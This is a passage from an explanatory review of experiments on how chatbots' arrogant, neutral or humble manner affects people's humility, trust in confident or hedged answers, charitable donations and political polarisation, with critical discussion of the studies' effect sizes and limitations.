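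The software also randomly assigned each person to one of six groups, which combined three chatbot demeanours (arrogant, neutral or humble) with a nudge or no nudge. In the nudge groups, GPT-4.1 checked each comment before it appeared. Humble comments appeared without a suggestion. If a comment was neutral or arrogant, the participant saw a suggestion for making it humbler, with a rewritten version, and could post the original, the rewrite or something in between. Because neutral comments also triggered suggestions, 170 of the 175 people in these groups saw at least one.

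Of the 513 people who enrolled, 412 completed the task. The analysis covers the 355 who also passed the attention checks, finished both surveys and wrote enough comments. Of these, 121 had an arrogant chatbot, 125 had a neutral one and 109 had a humble one.

The researchers measured three outcomes. The first was the average humility of a person's comments, each of which the GPT-4.1 classifier scored as -1, 0 or 1. The second was the change in the person's self-rated humility, based on eight statements they rated from 1 to 10 before and after the discussion. The third was the number of comments, which was not in the researchers' preregistered plan.

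### Effects on comments and self-ratings

The table shows how much each condition changed the outcomes. The figures for arrogant and humble chatbots are differences from neutral chatbots, and those for the nudge are differences from no nudge. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Outcome | Arrogant chatbots | Humble chatbots | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility of comments, from -1 to 1 | -0.12* | +0.10* | +0.25* |
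| Change in self-rated humility, ten-point scale | -0.23* | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Number of comments | +0.35 | +0.71 | -0.13 |

A change of -0.12 could mean that about 12 in every 100 comments moved one step down, from humble to neutral or from neutral to arrogant, or that 6 in 100 moved two steps, from humble to arrogant. An average can't show which happened, so the arrogant chatbots may have provoked insults or merely discouraged people from asking questions and conceding points.

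The effect is small. The average comment has an estimated score of 0.23 with neutral chatbots and no nudge, and 0.11 with arrogant chatbots, which is still slightly humble. The topic and the side a person took mattered at least as much, with groups defined by topic and stance differing from the reference group by 0.11 to 0.35. Adjusting for these differences did not change the effects of demeanour.

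The figures are also imprecise. Based on the standard errors, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly -0.22 to -0.02 for arrogant chatbots and 0.00 to 0.20 for humble ones. However, the classifier's errors probably make the measured effects smaller than the true ones.

### Results with and without the nudge

The figures above average over people who did and did not receive the nudge. D'Alonzo and colleagues also fitted a model in which the effect of the chatbots' demeanour could differ between these two groups. Adding up its coefficients gives the following average scores for comments.

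| Chatbots | Without nudge | With nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Arrogant | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Neutral | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Humble | 0.30 | 0.61 |

The column without the nudge better shows the effect of a chatbot's manner alone. In that column, arrogant chatbots lowered the average score by 0.19, a statistically significant drop that is larger than the headline figure. Humble chatbots raised it by only 0.02, which is not significant. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of humble chatbots came from people who also received suggestions for humbler wording.

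Humble chatbots may still have a modest effect on their own, in either direction, because only 53 people talked to one without the nudge and the standard error was 0.08. The results also don't prove that the nudge makes humble chatbots more effective or protects people from arrogant ones. D'Alonzo and colleagues write that the nudge worked better with arrogant and humble chatbots than with neutral ones, but neither difference is statistically significant.

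The weak result for humble chatbots is still surprising. The neutral prompt banned genuine questions and admissions of doubt, so humble chatbots should have had an easy advantage over neutral ones.

The nudge had the largest effect in the experiment, but its score is also the one most open to doubt, because some of the 0.25 may come from GPT-4.1 scoring wording it had suggested. The comparison of arrogant and neutral chatbots without the nudge does not have this problem, because those participants wrote their own comments.

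### Imitation or retaliation?

D'Alonzo and colleagues describe the result as possible "contagion", in which people pick up the humility or arrogance around them. But a person who calls a chatbot an idiot after it has called them one may be retaliating. The effect should disappear once the insults stop if people are retaliating, but carry over to the next conversation if they have learned a norm. The experiment did not follow participants into another discussion, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

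Another possible explanation is the questions the humble chatbots asked. Someone asked "What happened in your city?" will naturally answer with a first-person account or an opinion, which can be enough for a humble label. A chatbot could therefore raise a person's score by prompting this kind of reply, without making the person more aware of the limits of their knowledge.

The measured effect of demeanour is probably too small, because participants commented on the first post before any chatbot had replied. The chatbots' manner could not have influenced that comment. If the average included it, and a person wrote seven comments, an average effect of -0.12 would correspond to about -0.14 on the other six.

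A similar pattern appears between people on Reddit. D'Alonzo and colleagues used comments from March and April 2024 to classify ten political forums as humble or arrogant, then examined May comments by 3,640 people who had posted in both kinds. The same person's comments scored an average of 0.08 higher for humility in the humble forums. The classification was crude, since r/Libertarian counted as arrogant with an average score of -0.001 and r/PoliticalDiscussion as humble with 0.012. People also choose where to post and may go to one forum to argue and another to learn, so the analysis can't establish that the forum caused the difference.

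The experiment avoids that problem through random assignment, but participants knew they were talking to bots. Arrogance could have a larger effect between people, because an insult from a person may hurt more than one from a program. The effect could also be smaller, because people may feel freer to be rude to a program.

Some people are hostile to chatbots even when the chatbots are calm. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked to users who had posted toxic comments, and 21 percent of the conversations involved trolling or hostility, such as swearing at the bot. The chatbots usually stayed calm, which sometimes helped redirect the conversation, but many participants gave up. After the researchers changed their approach for a second wave of conversations, hostility fell from 29 to 11 percent among people who had responded to the opening question, and signs of self-reflection rose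 from 12 to 34 percent. The approach seems to matter, although the two waves may have differed in other ways.

### People who left

Many participants who talked to arrogant chatbots stopped because they felt the conversation had become too toxic. D'Alonzo and colleagues had anticipated this risk, but the dropouts complicate the results because the analysis covers only people who finished.

The dropouts could have biased the result in either direction. If the people who left were the most likely to return an insult, the true effect of arrogance is larger than the reported one. If they were the most patient and humble, the remaining group would look more arrogant even if the chatbots had changed nobody. The final group sizes are somewhat reassuring, with 121 people left in the arrogant condition and 109 in the humble one. The starting numbers for each demeanour are not reported, but if the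 software assigned people equally, each condition started with 171 and fewer people left the arrogant one.

The loss of participants matters more for engagement. People in every condition wrote more than six comments on average, although they needed only four, and D'Alonzo and colleagues suggest that social media companies could encourage humility without losing activity. But the comparison excludes anyone who wrote too few comments, so it can't show whether arrogant chatbots drive people away. Participants were also paid to complete the task, unlike users of a real website. If anything, humble chatbots seem to have encouraged discussion, with an increase of 0.71 comments that falls just short of statistical significance.

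### Why self-rated humility fell

A fall of 0.23 on the ten-point scale is equivalent to a person lowering their answers to about two of the eight statements by one point each. D'Alonzo and colleagues suggest that the behaviour around people may subconsciously influence them, and that they may see it as a reflection of their own character.

The statements suggest a simpler explanation. Four of the eight are about how the person regards people who disagree with them, for example "I can respect others, even if I disagree with them in important ways". Someone whose opponent has just belittled them for ten minutes may agree less with such statements because of that treatment, without feeling any surer of their own beliefs. Separate results for the statements about one's own knowledge would help test this.

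The size of the fall also depends on the statistical model. Without the nudge, arrogant chatbots lowered self-ratings by 0.10 relative to neutral ones, which is not significant. For people who received the nudge, the combined coefficients give a fall of 0.38. Repeated suggestions to be humbler while a chatbot was insulting them may have irritated people, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

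Some people may be more susceptible than others. In one of the planned analyses, arrogant chatbots lowered comment scores most among people who had rated themselves as humbler beforehand. However, the statistical model has about forty terms for 355 people, so this result needs another experiment to test it before it can be considered a finding.

### Authority without contempt

The main experiment by Genç and colleagues tested whether a chatbot that sounds superior without insulting anyone influences people's decisions. They had 360 previous charity donors from the EU and the UK talk for three minutes to one of the eight charity chatbots, four authoritative and four submissive. Each participant then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate and rated the chatbot's trustworthiness, competence, benevolence and riskiness.

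Genç and colleagues found that a chatbot's authority had no detectable effect on donations and accounted for almost none of the variation in them. They had expected authoritative chatbots to raise more money and make a better impression. Authority also had no significant effect on ratings of trust, competence or risk. Only the benevolence ratings differed, with people rating submissive chatbots 0.21 points higher, at the edge of statistical significance.

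That small advantage probably had little practical value. Donations rose by about €0.97 for each extra point of trust and €0.92 for each extra point of competence, but had no significant relation to benevolence, the impression that submissiveness seems to have improved. These are correlations, though, and people who already wanted to donate may have rated the chatbot more generously.

The lack of an effect is weak evidence about the effects of arrogance. People in the earlier check often failed to recognise the authoritative or submissive style, so many participants in the main experiment may not have noticed it. The study had enough people to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones. The authoritative prompt also contained no instruction to show contempt, and contempt may be what provoked people in the political experiment.

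The difference between pessimistic and optimistic chatbots was more noticeable. People found the pessimistic ones less trustworthy and less competent, and felt worse after talking to them, but gave them slightly more money. This difference was also at the edge of significance. Genç and colleagues suggest that people donated to relieve the bad mood the chatbot had caused, but they did not test this explanation. If this is right, a chatbot can influence people by being unpleasant even when they think less of it.

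An unpleasant manner can also backfire. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), participants described a blunt chatbot as forceful, rude or condescending. Most said they ignored its suggestions or became more determined to do what they had already intended. They reacted to a polite version mostly with approval or indifference. These self-reports may differ from what people would do, but they give developers little reason to expect that talking down to users will make them comply.

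Disagreement has a different effect from rudeness. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people had less trust in a chatbot that opposed their views than in other chatbots, but it changed their opinions more than a balanced or agreeing one did. All the chatbots in the political experiment opposed the participant, so people may have distrusted even the humble ones. D'Alonzo and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about abortion, climate change or immigration, so their experiment can't show whether arrogance or humility is more persuasive.

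The same study provides some evidence that a chatbot can influence how people talk to others afterwards. After talking to a chatbot that always agreed with them, people used more expressions of agreement in their next online discussion with another person. This comes closer to showing that people pick up a chatbot's manner than the political experiment could, although it concerns agreement rather than humility.

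### Trust in hedged and assertive answers

Many people use a chatbot to get answers, not to argue. An arrogant manner puts them more at risk of believing something false than of becoming rude.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether confident wording makes people less careful. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its explanation. Some explanations were sound, while others left out an important step, contradicted themselves or included invented details. The wording of each explanation was also hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

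Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but had almost no effect on agreement or trust. A developer who only asked users how much they trusted the chatbot would therefore miss the drop in error reports. The coefficient of -0.49 means confident wording multiplied the odds of reporting an error by about 0.61. If 50 in 100 readers would report an error in a neutrally worded explanation, about 38 would report it in a confident one.

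Confident wording may have made people less willing to object to anything, much as telling a model to stand firm makes it less willing to accept any correction. The result does not show that confident wording made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad, because the estimate also covers the sound explanations, in which 15.5 percent of readers reported errors that weren't there. In either case, more real errors would go unnoticed.

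Emphatic wording may not be needed to produce this effect. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites earlier findings that people rely on plain answers even more than on answers with words such as "definitely". If so, an arrogant clerk who says "Platform 4, obviously" might be no more convincing than one who just says "Platform 4". To test an instruction to be humble, it would then be useful to compare hedged answers with plain ones, because users normally see plain answers.

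Hedges make people more cautious, but more in some languages than in others. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions with only the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. Japanese speakers hedge more in general, so a hedge probably conveys less doubt to them. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, but people's tendency to discount these hedges cancelled out the benefit. Instructing a model to be humble might therefore do little to stop Japanese users from trusting wrong answers, even if it works in English.

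Hedges also have to appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedges placed only on wrong answers lowered the model's perceived confidence by 50 points and reduced acceptance of those answers. To place them this way, the researchers had to know which answers were wrong. When hedging depended on the model's own uncertainty instead, hedges appeared on 29 wrong answers and 13 right ones, and none of the changes in acceptance were statistically significant. Acceptance of the hedged wrong answers did fall by 15.8 percentage points, so the study may have been too small to confirm a real benefit.

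A chatbot can also make people less cautious simply by being available. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer difficult questions. Those without AI advice declined 36 percent of the time in one experiment and 44 percent in another, while those who could ask an AI declined substantially less often. Admitting ignorance is a central part of humility. The experiments did not vary the AI's tone, but a modest manner might not offset the temptation to answer when AI help is available.

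### Humility and polarisation

Researchers hope to make online discussion humbler partly because they expect this to reduce political polarisation. D'Alonzo and colleagues cite *Intellectual humility's effects on political polarization and engagement* (Stroud and Murray, 2025) as evidence that greater humility goes with less polarisation, and say that their own results on engagement are similar to its findings. Their experiment did not measure polarisation, so it can't show whether people who write humbler comments to a chatbot also become less hostile to the other party.

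A study by Bowes and Tasimi found a similar association for politics and religion. According to PsyPost's *Intellectual humility is linked to less political and religious polarization*, humility did not consistently protect people against other influences that predict polarisation. The few protective effects were linked to people's ability to separate their ego from their beliefs. None of the codebook's humble labels measures this ability directly, and a person could learn to write "I may be wrong" while still feeling personally attacked by every objection.

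Humbler comments might even have a political downside. People who rated themselves as humble before the experiment also wrote humbler comments during it. D'Alonzo and colleagues acknowledge the objection that making such people even humbler could let less humble and more extreme voices dominate. They reject its assumption that one side's concessions strengthen the other, but they want researchers to test it. The objection would be stronger if humble chatbots mainly influenced people who were already humble, but the experiment was too small to show whether they do.

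So far, chatbots that explicitly teach people about humility have produced clearer changes in how people rate their own humility than chatbots that only act humble. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) randomly assigned 400 people to a guided conversation about intellectual humility or an unrelated one of similar length. In the guided conversation, a language model explained the idea, then asked questions that led people to apply it to examples and come up with their own.

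Self-rated humility rose by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale after the guided conversation and by 0.07 after the unrelated one, a difference of 0.19. Among the 346 people who returned after two weeks, the difference was still 0.19. In the guided group, 14.5 percent of people had an increase too large for measurement error to explain, compared with 4.5 percent in the other group. Some people may have rated themselves as humbler because the guided conversation had taught them that humility is valuable.

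By comparison, the humble chatbots in the political experiment raised self-rated humility by a statistically insignificant 0.08 on a longer scale. The nudge made people's comments humbler but didn't change their self-ratings. Mahjabin and Baten's lesson raised self-ratings, but no one has tested whether its participants would also argue more humbly about abortion or immigration.
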